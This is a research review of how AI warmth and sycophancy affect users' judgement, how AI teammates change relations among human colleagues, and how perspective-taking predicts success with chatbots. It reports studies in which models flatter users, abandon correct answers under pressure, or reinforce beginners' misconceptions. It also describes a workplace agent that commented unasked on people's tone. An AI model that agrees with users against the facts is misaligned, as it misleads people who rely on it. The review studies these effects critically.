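Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn warmth and agreement together because the two often occur together in human writing. People comforting a friend, for example, tend to avoid contradicting them. But a model can be warm without agreeing. Dana's agent could sympathise about her week and still tell her that the total was 421.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains that a chatbot can endorse someone's view of events in the same gentle language it would use to acknowledge their feelings, so users cannot tell from tone alone which it is doing. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a scoring rule that separates the two. The rule counts a reply as endorsing what someone did if it praises them and also calls their decision right, but not if it only says their feelings are valid.

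Shi and colleagues tried to teach three models when to be warm, using training examples that were direct for mathematics, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This made all three somewhat less sycophantic, but not consistently more empathic. Instructions can also help. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to be warm in every reply, but it scored higher than under any other instruction they tried when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

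Another approach is to change the character a model plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with 275 personas and found that models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable personas. But they were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one. These attempts have reduced agreement with users, but none has shown that a model can be made warmer without making something else worse.

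Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 model specification, which asks its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 article in which Anthropic describes wanting its model to have a "warm relationship" with users. They also note that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality because it made the chatbot too sycophantic. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

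### How people respond to a model that agrees with them

The *Nature* study did not include people working with a model. Its results matter for collaboration if people trust a warm model more even though it is less trustworthy, because they would then rely on it too much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's agreement affects people's judgement. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either took their side or criticised them. People whose AI took their side felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. Even so, they trusted the AI 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again.

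A second experiment tested agreement and friendliness separately. Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine being in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Only agreement changed people's judgement. The one detectable effect of style, which was barely significant, was that the warm style reduced the extra moral trust that came from agreement.

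Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern with 224 people. A chatbot that shifted towards the user's opinion won more trust if its tone was neutral and less if it also paid compliments. Perhaps agreement looks like an independent opinion unless it comes with compliments, which make it look like flattery. If so, an agent that agrees with everything may mislead Dana more if it sounds detached than if it gushes.

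An important limit of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral AI. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, the critical version in the live chats was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from a harsh AI making people doubt themselves.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or estimate a tax bill. People first reported which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while another group had no AI. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer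 together than those without AI. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent had predicted the reverse.

The chatbot still supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and Conlon and Schwardmann think people allow for its bias. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, opposing views converged less, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. So users do not want unlimited agreement, but they may want some. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it for understanding them best, not for giving the most useful advice.

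### Whether agreement spoils the work

Few of these experiments scored a piece of work, and the results of those that did conflict. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. A mildly sycophantic assistant can evidently be better than none, though a less sycophantic one might have helped more.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the clearest evidence of harm. Beginners worked with an AI to find faults in machine-learning programs. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions, made them rely on it too much and led to poor results, and most people did not notice its sycophancy. Warnings may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a chatbot but did not protect them from its influence.

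People may be better at judging whether to trust a model when they can check its answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people used a model to answer factual questions, and those whose model agreed with false claims came to trust it less. A beginner looking for a bug in a program cannot check the model's answers in the same way.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. A simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right on 82 per cent of questions, the one with no special instructions on 60 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic one on 9 per cent. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on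 general knowledge.

In the first of two studies, 200 participants each discussed public policy with one of the versions. They trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful than the others. In the second study, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the four groups.

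People's ratings of the AI were therefore a poor guide to how well it stood up to them, and higher ratings did not lead to better emails. There could still be a useful difference between the versions, because emails improved by 0.3 points out of 5 on average and the margins of error would allow gaps of up to about 0.2 between versions. The task was also easy, and the AI had few facts to get wrong. Naveed and Fain did not vary warmth separately from agreement, so people may have rated the accurate version lower for its tone, for disagreeing with them, or for both. A stronger test would give people harder tasks in which they sometimes start with a wrong belief, and would compare a warm AI that corrects them with a warm one that does not.

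## How an AI teammate changes relations between human colleagues

Most experiments so far study one person interacting with an AI. People at work usually have human colleagues too, and research on human teams links good performance to trust and psychological safety among people. An AI could please each member of a team and still lead them to talk less to one another.

In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a randomised experiment. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates worked in 33 groups of three, typing in a shared chat for about 18 minutes. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr", an AI running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and told to act as a peer and avoid a chatbot's service language.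 Each group had to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain as a storm approached, and justify its decision. Midway through, the groups learned that the stranded climber had ignored weather warnings.

### How software scores a conversation

The researchers scored the chats with group communication analysis. The software represents each message's meaning as a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages on similar subjects, and compares each message with earlier ones. A person's responsivity is how closely their messages follow the meaning of teammates' recent messages, and their social impact is how closely teammates' later messages follow theirs. Newness is how much of a message's meaning no one has yet expressed in the conversation, and communication density is how much meaning a message conveys for its length.

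Suppose Dana, the claims worker, writes that the March total is high because of a hailstorm. A colleague's reply that most of the hail claims came from the north would raise the colleague's responsivity and Dana's social impact, and the mention of the north would add something new. A reply of "good point" would probably add little to either score, because it has almost no content to compare, though Dana might appreciate it more. The scores therefore measure whether people take up one another's subjects, not whether they are kind or have good ideas.

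### The most talkative member of every team

The AI talked more than either student in all 16 of its groups, but it scored lower than the students on newness and communication density.

Students who worked with the AI had an average responsivity of 0.065, about a third lower than the 0.098 in all-human groups. Their social impact was lower by a similar proportion (0.068 against 0.099). Their average rating of how valued, accepted and connected they felt was also lower (4.58 against 5.27), though this difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. They gave significantly lower ratings for status, meaning how equally the group shared voice and influence.

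Among the 16 groups, students felt less valued where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −.52). With so few groups, the margin of error runs from almost no correlation to a very strong one. The study also did not experimentally vary how much the AI talked, and students who felt left out for some other reason may have written less, leaving the AI with a larger share.

SmarterArticles also reports that each student participated less in the AI groups, and interprets this as a sign that the AI crowded students out. But the method scores participation relative to an equal share, so the scores in any group add up to zero. If the AI writes more than its share, the students' average score must be below zero, however much they write.

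A more serious difficulty is that students in AI groups had one human teammate, while students in all-human groups had two. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that smaller groups of people behave differently anyway. Adding groups of two students without an AI, or of three students with one, would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer people. The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group widened during the session and concluded that the AI's effect was immediate, but a missing third person would also make a difference from the start.

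Graffius also notes that the experiment lacked a strong measure of decision quality and used one fixed persona. A different persona might well have had different effects, as the supportive and contrarian personas did in the disguised groups of *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

### An earlier study that found no such cost

The same research group had already run a larger study with a GPT-4 teammate, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 179 students to 37 all-human groups and 37 groups of two students and an AI. Each group had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by how useful they would be for surviving after a crash on the moon or in a cold wilderness.

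GPT-4 behaved much as Gemini did a year later. Its messages were about three times as long as the students', although it was instructed to keep them short. Its newness score was 0.45, compared with 0.58 for its human teammates, and its communication density was 0.04, compared with 0.35. But the students did not respond to one another any less.

| Students' average score | 2025, all-human groups | 2025, groups with AI | 2026, all-human groups | 2026, groups with AI |
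|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Social impact | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.068 |

In 2025, both scores were slightly higher with an AI, but neither difference was significant. The two studies therefore found differences in opposite directions on the measures that matter most for relations between people. If scores varied as much in the 2026 study as in the 2025 one, responsivity fell by roughly 0.7 standard deviations in 2026, large enough that a study of 74 groups should have shown some sign of it.

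The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. People ranking 15 items keep naming the same items, so their messages will resemble one another in any group. A moral dilemma leaves more room for people to talk past each other. The AI in the 2025 study was also instructed to be empathetic and to adapt to its teammates' tone. Students who worked with it used more social words than students in all-human groups (12.6 per cent of words against 9.6), although that analysis treated 2,655 pieces of text from only 216 speakers as independent.

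The findings in *Coordinating Minds*, an April 2026 conference abstract, are closer to the mountain-rescue result. Undergraduates in all-human teams reported more mutual learning than those in teams with an AI collaborator, and thought their teams considered ideas more inclusively. The abstract may not be independent evidence, because its set-up, a structured problem on a chat platform, is very similar to that of the California studies.

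These studies don't show whether the work suffered, but a different kind of experiment offers a hint. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI took the role of "ThrustPilot" in a team operating a set of controls. It talked more often and for longer than its human teammates, who talked less than people in all-human teams. The human-AI teams performed worse, and the researchers suggest that the reduced communication may have contributed. The AI's own skill at the controls could also have played a part.

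### Five weeks with the same AI

An awkward first session may be a poor guide to how a team works with an AI over months. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams through weekly chats of about ten minutes with an AI called Alex Ivy, and included 48 students in the analysis. The software limited Alex to roughly 30 per cent of the turns, so it could not dominate as the mountain-rescue AI did. Nine teams had a version that challenged quick agreement, and eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions but could not propose solutions.

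Students rated the supportive version of the AI as less helpful in every session, by about 1.6 standard deviations. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams rated theirs at the start, but higher by the last session.

Nixon and colleagues offer two explanations. The supportive AI may gradually have helped people include one another, or the teams may have bonded while coping with an irritating teammate. Teams that found the AI less helpful improved more (a correlation of .64), which fits the second explanation. But the teams with the supportive AI were also the ones that found it less helpful, and 17 teams are too few to separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of disliking it. The researchers also changed both versions of the AI after the first session and left two later sessions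 out of the main analysis.

Because every team had an AI, the study can't show whether the loss of belonging fades with time. It does show that an AI's usefulness can increase while the state of the team gets worse. Students found Alex Ivy more helpful in the sessions where it wrote more, but students in the mountain-rescue groups felt less valued when the AI was more talkative. Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found Alex Ivy. They judged it by what it did each week, much as the quiz players judged their AI teammates.

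### Words and attention that pass from an AI to people

An AI can also affect how people talk to one another after they have finished using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. For some participants, the model was instructed to suggest warm and empathic replies, and for the rest it was instructed to stress company guidelines. Each person then spent about five minutes telling an interviewer how a customer service team should handle complaints. The interviewer did not know which version the person had used.

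The researchers counted how many words in each remark had also appeared in that person's ChatGPT session. Anyone discussing complaints will use words such as "response", so they compared this count with the overlap between the same remark and the session of a random person who had used the other version. Remarks shared an average of 3.00 words with the person's own session and 2.79 with the other person's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about one extra word in every five remarks. Using a statistical model that allowed for the length of remarks and differences between people, the researchers estimated the increase at 16 per cent, or just under half a word per remark. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, which is more than either figure supports.

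In their second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people (69 in total) spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed times. In some teams the messages gave useful hints, and in others they were misleading or irrelevant. The voice was either a professional actor's or robotic.

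After the assistant used a term for one of the puzzle's main elements, a team's use of that term rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Teams also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. Unhelpful assistants had little influence on the terms teams used for the main elements, but teams' use of their words for minor things, such as the gems, still rose by about 11 points. People seem to have resisted an unhelpful assistant's wording only for the things they were paying attention to.

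Most participants did not trust the assistant, and 77 per cent did not regard it as part of the team. An AI can therefore steer what a group talks about without trust or rapport, so distrust is poor protection against an AI that steers people badly.

The results on cohesion are less certain. The researchers used pronouns as a sign of cohesion, because close groups tend to say "we" a lot. Teams with a human-sounding assistant said "we" often when it was helpful and rarely when it was unhelpful. Cohesion looked strongest with an unhelpful robotic voice, perhaps because people could easily unite against something so plainly mechanical, much as teams may have bonded over Alex Ivy. But each version had only five teams, so one or two talkative teams could have produced these results. Every team also had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether adding one helped or harmed cohesion.

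The teams' answers to a questionnaire about shared strategy also differed between versions. The paper reports a p-value of .041 for that difference, but its test statistic would give about .002. The test also treated the 69 people as independent, although they worked in 20 teams.

### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

An AI can distance office colleagues from one another without joining their conversations, because people can ask it the questions they used to ask each other. In October 2026, Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues described in the *Harvard Business Review* a survey of more than 1,000 desk workers in 20 industries. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, reports that trust and coordination were at least 20 per cent lower where people asked AI instead of a colleague.

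Werdmuller writes that trust and coordination drop when people start asking an AI, but a survey can't show that. People on a team with little trust have good reason to take their questions elsewhere, and a badly coordinated team may have nobody free to answer them. The survey report is more careful, stating that trust and coordination "seemed to erode".

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* found in an experiment that using AI makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, which gives some support to the idea that AI use comes before the reluctance to ask. The 248 knowledge workers each judged about ten invented work situations, which varied in whether and how they used AI for a task. The effect was especially strong in brainstorming, and larger for non-managers than for managers. People were more inclined to ask for help when the AI was in a shared workspace where colleagues could see them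 using it. The experiment measured only what people said they intended to do in these situations.

Asking colleagues fewer questions saves them time, so it is not always a loss. The loss is greater if people miss the conversations in which they learn whom to trust. Dana might get a faster answer about a claims code from the agent, but she would not find out that the new colleague knows the codes by heart.

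### An agent in the team's own chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes what happened when a large technology company put an AI agent into the chats and documents of more than 20 teams for five months. The agent, called Team Agent, had a friendly manner and could act without being asked. It filed software bugs, summarised discussions, suggested meetings and sent people private comments on their tone. Google researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026.

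Several people felt watched. "It feels like big brother," one said. After the agent commented on people's tone, another felt they had to be "super positive all the time". Some moved conversations about hiring to chats without the agent, and one person thought their team was using its main chat less. This resembles a loss of psychological safety, although the researchers did not measure it with a scale.

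The agent also confused the signals colleagues send one another. When someone asked for help and the agent reacted, teammates assumed someone was handling it and kept quiet. When two colleagues were enjoying a debate, the agent proposed that they meet to settle it, and one then had to turn down a meeting with the other, though neither had wanted it. The agent could also bring people together. It found a design document that had been lost in the chat since an engineer sent it a month earlier, and the engineer's technical lead approved it.

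The agent's friendliness divided people. One team gave it a name and a gender, and a member of that team trusted it more for being sociable. Someone else said, "I never imagined it was going to try to be my friend." Several participants agreed that the agent should get more freedom only after showing it could do small jobs well. One team thought trust should follow good work, so it treated the agent like a new employee and kept it to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat.

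The interviews can't show how common these reactions were, because the researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Some of the agent's developers also co-wrote the paper, although they saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The claim that people used the main chat less is based on one person's impression, not on a count of messages before and after the agent arrived.

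Studies using chat analysis, questionnaires, hypothetical scenarios and interviews all give some evidence that people turn to one another less when an AI is present. This agreement carries some weight because the methods have different weaknesses. Short chats between students are artificial, but employees also noticed the change over several months. The employees may have remembered selectively, but that can't have affected the scores that software calculated from chat logs.

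But these studies agree only loosely. They measured different outcomes (responsivity, belonging, asking for help and speaking freely), and the largest of the chat studies found no fall in responsivity. The agents were also unusually intrusive. The mountain-rescue AI talked more than anyone else in every group, and the company had deliberately made Team Agent highly proactive. The studies are therefore better evidence that intrusive agents can cause harm than that AI teammates in general do. An agent that speaks only when asked a question might still reduce how often colleagues consult one another, but it would be less likely to intrude on their conversations.

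### When colleagues trust the AI unequally

Researchers usually average a team's trust in an AI, which hides disagreement. Three colleagues who each rate their trust at 5 out of 7 have the same average as three who rate it at 7, 6 and 2, but the second team may argue about whether to send the AI's tables without checking them.

In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue that members of a team will trust the same AI to different degrees because they differ in experience, understanding of the system and general readiness to trust. They propose that the effect on teamwork depends on both the average level of trust and its spread, and that a wide spread makes it harder to agree on when to use the AI's advice and can lead to conflict and worse decisions. They also propose that psychological safety protects a team from this harm. If Dana's sceptical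 colleague feels safe, she explains that the agent once mixed up two regions, so the others learn what to check, instead of keeping quiet or redoing the tables on her own.

Nols and colleagues base their argument on research with human teams, which has linked uneven trust to worse performance and found that disagreement can help a team whose members feel safe with one another. They offer no data of their own on teams with an AI, and none of the experiments described here tests their proposal. The interviews at the technology company fit the first step of the argument, since people reacted in opposite ways to the same agent. But the interviews also suggest that an agent that comments on people's tone may reduce psychological safety, which the proposal treats as something a team already has. The team would then have less protection just when colleagues disagree about the agent.

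A proper test would score the decisions of four kinds of team, combining even or uneven trust in the AI with high or low psychological safety. It would need far more teams than these studies had. If uneven trust lowered scores by half a standard deviation in teams with low safety and not at all in teams with high safety, researchers would need about 500 teams for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

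## Knowing what the AI knows as a rival explanation

Some people do much better than others with the same AI. Trust and rapport might explain this, but so might skill at working out what the AI knows, what information it lacks and where it is likely to go wrong. Psychologists call the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or intends "theory of mind". It predicts which people improve the human teams they join, and Riedl and Weidmann (2026) asked in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* whether it also predicts who works well with an AI.

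They reanalysed data that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected for *ChatBench*. In that experiment, 667 people in the United States answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Chang and colleagues assigned the model at random, paid ten cents for each correct answer and gave no advice on how to use the chatbot. They also disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type the question themselves and often changed it.

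Working alone, people got 55.5 per cent of the questions right. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions and differences between people, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. In their 2025 version, the estimates were 29 and 23 points. People always used the AI last, but practice is unlikely to explain the gains, because some people tried the nine questions alone before using the chatbot and did slightly worse on them than in the first round.

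### Two abilities instead of one

Suppose Dana, the claims worker, gets two of her three solo questions right and six of her nine with the AI. The proportions are the same, but if the nine were harder, she did better with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two:

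chance of a right answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and at two units higher it is 88 per cent. About 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with an AI, so the model can estimate how hard each question was in both conditions.

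Riedl and Weidmann fitted two versions of this model. One gave each person a single ability, and the other gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with the AI. The second version better predicted answers left out of the fitting, by about five times the standard error (the margin of uncertainty) in the comparison. Someone's solo score is therefore an incomplete guide to how well they will do with an AI.

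It is less clear how much joint ability differs from solo ability. The two correlated at .34 in the main analysis, but three questions are a very rough test of solo ability. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was .64 (margin of error .48 to .79). Even abilities estimated from two sets of solo questions correlated at .82 rather than 1 (.61 to .98). These ranges overlap, so joint ability may differ from solo ability only somewhat more than one solo test differs from another.

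People who did worse on their own gained most from the AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that it narrowed the skill gap by 59 per cent, but that is the fall in variance, a squared measure. The standard deviation fell by about 35 per cent, partly because the strongest people had few wrong answers left to correct.

### Whether the gains were more than copying

People could have gained by copying the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann argue against this explanation, partly because people also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. The gain on those questions was 0.80 units of ability, enough to raise someone's chance of a right answer from 50 to 69 per cent. On questions the AI could solve, the gain was 1.40 units, enough to raise that chance from 50 to 80 per cent.

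The researchers classified a question as one the AI "could not solve alone" if the AI got it right no more than half the time when it had to reply with a single letter, without any working. But a chatbot in conversation can work through a problem first. Chang and colleagues also tested the models with free answers, and both did far better. The table averages their results across subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each.

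| Share of questions right | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, one letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free answer | 87% | 64% |
| Person with immediate access to the AI | 78% | 69% |

Riedl and Weidmann compare the pairs with the figures in the first row, and on that comparison both models seem to gain from a human partner. The second row shows that people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. These pairs met the easier standard of success, beating people alone, but not the harder one of beating both partners. People with Llama met the harder standard on average. But Llama was better than people at mathematics and physics, while people were better at moral questions. Giving each subject to the stronger partner would have produced a score of about 70 per cent, much the same as the pairs achieved.

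A later part of Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, which uses the free-answer scores, gives better evidence of a joint gain. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 percentage points better (margin of error 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always following whichever partner was more likely to be right. Copying can't easily explain that gain, but it is much smaller than 24 points and covers only the hardest questions.

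The conversations also suggest why people did worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which someone got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of them, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. In 69 per cent of these conversations, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question, and often left out something the AI needed to solve it.

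### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar model to data that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In that experiment, 1,621 people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, while the others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but could not ask it questions.

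People working with the AI did better on average than either people or the AI alone. The gains came entirely from questions the AI got right, where people with its advice scored 6 to 25 percentage points higher than people without it. They scored 11 to 14 points lower on the questions the AI got wrong, and did worse than people working alone on all 23 of them.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation allows a kind of collaboration that fixed advice does not. That is plausible, because a person in a conversation can ask the AI for its working or point out a mistake. But the two datasets define an AI error differently. In Bansal's data, an error means that the advice people saw was wrong, whereas in the quiz data it means that the AI was wrong in a separate test, so it may still have given the person the right answer. Chang and colleagues found that when people correctly answered questions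 the AI nearly always got wrong in free answers, the AI had given them the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same AI, and let only some people reply to it.

### Scoring theory of mind from messages

Riedl and Weidmann assessed theory of mind in the quiz experiment from people's messages to the AI, not with a test. The language model GPT-4.1 read the messages each person sent about a question and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as explaining what the AI needed to know, describing one's own level of knowledge, asking the AI to justify an answer and suggesting it might be wrong. A message scored low if it assumed the AI knew something it had no way of knowing, or treated it like a search engine.

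*Want to get better at using AI?*, an article about the research from Riedl's university, Northeastern, gives examples from participants. Some people began with "Help me answer this question" but did not include the question. Others told the AI they were "not good at math" and asked it to explain the problem as if they were 12 years old. The second kind of message gives the AI information about the person that it could not otherwise know.

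The ratings seem to measure something real, though not precisely. Nine sets of ratings, produced by several models using differently worded instructions, agreed well with each other. Riedl and Weidmann also asked 32 people to rate 120 conversations. Individual human raters agreed poorly with one another (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their averages were much more consistent. GPT-4.1 agreed moderately with those averages (0.42).

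People whose messages showed more theory of mind did better with the AI. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 0.65 more units of ability when working with the AI than when working alone, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 1.26. The link with solo performance was 0.40, but it could easily be zero (range −0.16 to 0.99). Because these ranges are wide, the finding that theory of mind predicts joint but not solo performance is uncertain. A moderate link with solo ability is still possible, and a test with three questions per person would often miss it.

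Users' theory of mind also predicted the quality of the AI's replies, which GPT-4.1 rated separately, while their solo ability did not. Within a session, the AI's reply tended to be better when a person's messages showed more theory of mind than usual for them. This makes it less likely that the link comes only from fixed differences between people, such as experience with chatbots.

The link between theory of mind and better results could still come from clear writing. A complete, specific message will get a better reply whether or not the writer thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length of people's messages, their spelling, how concrete their words were and how much they changed the question, and the link became stronger. But none of these controls accounts for whether the message included the one fact needed to solve the problem. They acknowledge that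 they cannot show theory of mind caused the better results.

The score also comes only from the part of the experiment where people used the AI. Someone who lost interest halfway through would write careless messages and answer badly in that part, but their earlier solo score would be unaffected. A stronger study would measure people's theory of mind beforehand with an established test. Better still, it would randomly assign some people to a short lesson in working out what an AI needs to know and others to a friendlier AI, then compare their results.

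### Perspective-taking without warmth

Northeastern University's article presents the skill as empathy, and Riedl calls it "good old-fashioned soft skills" there. Empathy has a cognitive side, which is understanding another's point of view, and an emotional side, which is sharing or caring about their feelings. The ratings cover only the cognitive side, and they concern a person taking the AI's perspective, whereas designers try to build agents that empathize with people. For instance, Dana would use this skill if she told her agent that the hail claims were in a separate file, which would help even if the agent were not sympathetic.

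The original scoring gave some credit for rapport, such as saying "hello" or "thanks". Riedl and Weidmann repeated the analysis with a narrower score that counted only reasoning about what the AI knew or believed. The link with joint performance rose from 0.65 to 1.53 per point, but people differed much less on the narrower score, with a standard deviation of 0.37 against 0.94. For two people one standard deviation apart, the link is therefore about the same on both scores (1.53 × 0.37 = 0.57, and 0.65 × 0.94 = 0.61), which suggests that it did not depend on rapport.

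This weakens the claim that people need to feel understood by an AI to work well with it, since people gained a great deal from the two chatbots even though neither had any special warmth. But the experiment did not vary the AI's manner or measure trust or rapport, so it can't show that theory of mind matters more than either of them.

The skill may also work partly through trust, since someone who knows what an AI is good at can trust it on some questions and not others. Riedl and Weidmann looked at 1,395 cases in which either a person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. They added the share of right first answers that people kept to the share of right AI answers that people adopted. The sum was 1.47, and it would have been 1 if people had chosen without regard to who was right. In the invented example of 100 questions, the sum fell from 1.47 to 1.03 when the person came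 to trust the AI more.

The findings may also depend on the task. A quiz question has one right answer, and a person can solve it in a few minutes without learning a colleague's habits or admitting a serious mistake. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger model that answers nearly every such question leaves its partner little to add. Riedl and Weidmann expect the opposite on more varied work, because people with high joint ability gained most on the questions the AI was good at. However, that pattern comes from comparing questions, with only two models.

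### When the AI models the person

Designers could also try to improve the AI's theory of mind, so that it understands the user better. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using the same quiz questions and the same two base models. They tried prompting the models to consider the user's perspective and training them on puzzles about what characters in a story believe. These techniques had improved the models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests.

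The seven modified models did no better on the quiz, with overall accuracy changing by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. But in counselling conversations, GPT-4o's empathy score rose from 6.52 to as much as 6.91. The modified models seemed more caring without being more useful on tasks with a right answer. When 100 people ranked replies from the different versions in emotional conversations, they showed no significant preference.

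Training an AI to predict what its user will say next may work better. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model to draft a reply, predict the user's response and revise the draft if the predicted response was a complaint. On mathematics problems, the model's final accuracy was 79.6 per cent, against 74.1 per cent for a model trained with similar rewards but without this method. Training the predictions also reduced the number of replies the user had to send, by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing. Encouraging the model to ask more questions lowered its scores on all three kinds of task.

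The results may differ because Zeng and colleagues trained on the task itself, while Gong and colleagues mostly used techniques designed for story puzzles. Both studies used simulated users for the scored tasks, which is a serious limitation because Chang and colleagues found that a simulated user greatly overestimated how well people do with an AI unless they first trained it on real conversations. The simulated user rarely made human mistakes, such as leaving out part of the question.

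### Who checks what in a simulated team

In a team, somebody must also know which member to ask and who is responsible for checking each step. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this in 1,482 data analysis sessions. Teams worked on 38 archaeology problems, such as finding the century in which copper use first peaked. Each team had an AI agent and up to two simulated human collaborators, all played by the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. One collaborator had instructions to focus on the data and the other on the meaning of the question.

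Some teams only shared a workspace. Others had a coordination structure, so before starting they wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. They also chose which actions required a particular member's approval. The table gives both groups' average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Team | Shared workspace only | With coordination structure |
|---|---|---|
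| AI agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without the structure, the largest team did worst, although its members exchanged the most messages. In the copper problem, the simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request, and it submitted the wrong century. In a team with the structure, the specialist checked before the agent wrote its answer, and the answer was right. The largest team scored 0.69 with only the written plan, 0.64 with only the approvals, and 0.76 with both.

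The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest result. The structured team scored 0.76 and the agent working alone scored 0.71, but that gap is about the size of the margin of uncertainty in each score, so it may be due to chance. Every team member ran on the same model, so adding a "specialist" added instructions but no new knowledge. Real colleagues know different things, which could make them more useful to a team but also harder to coordinate.

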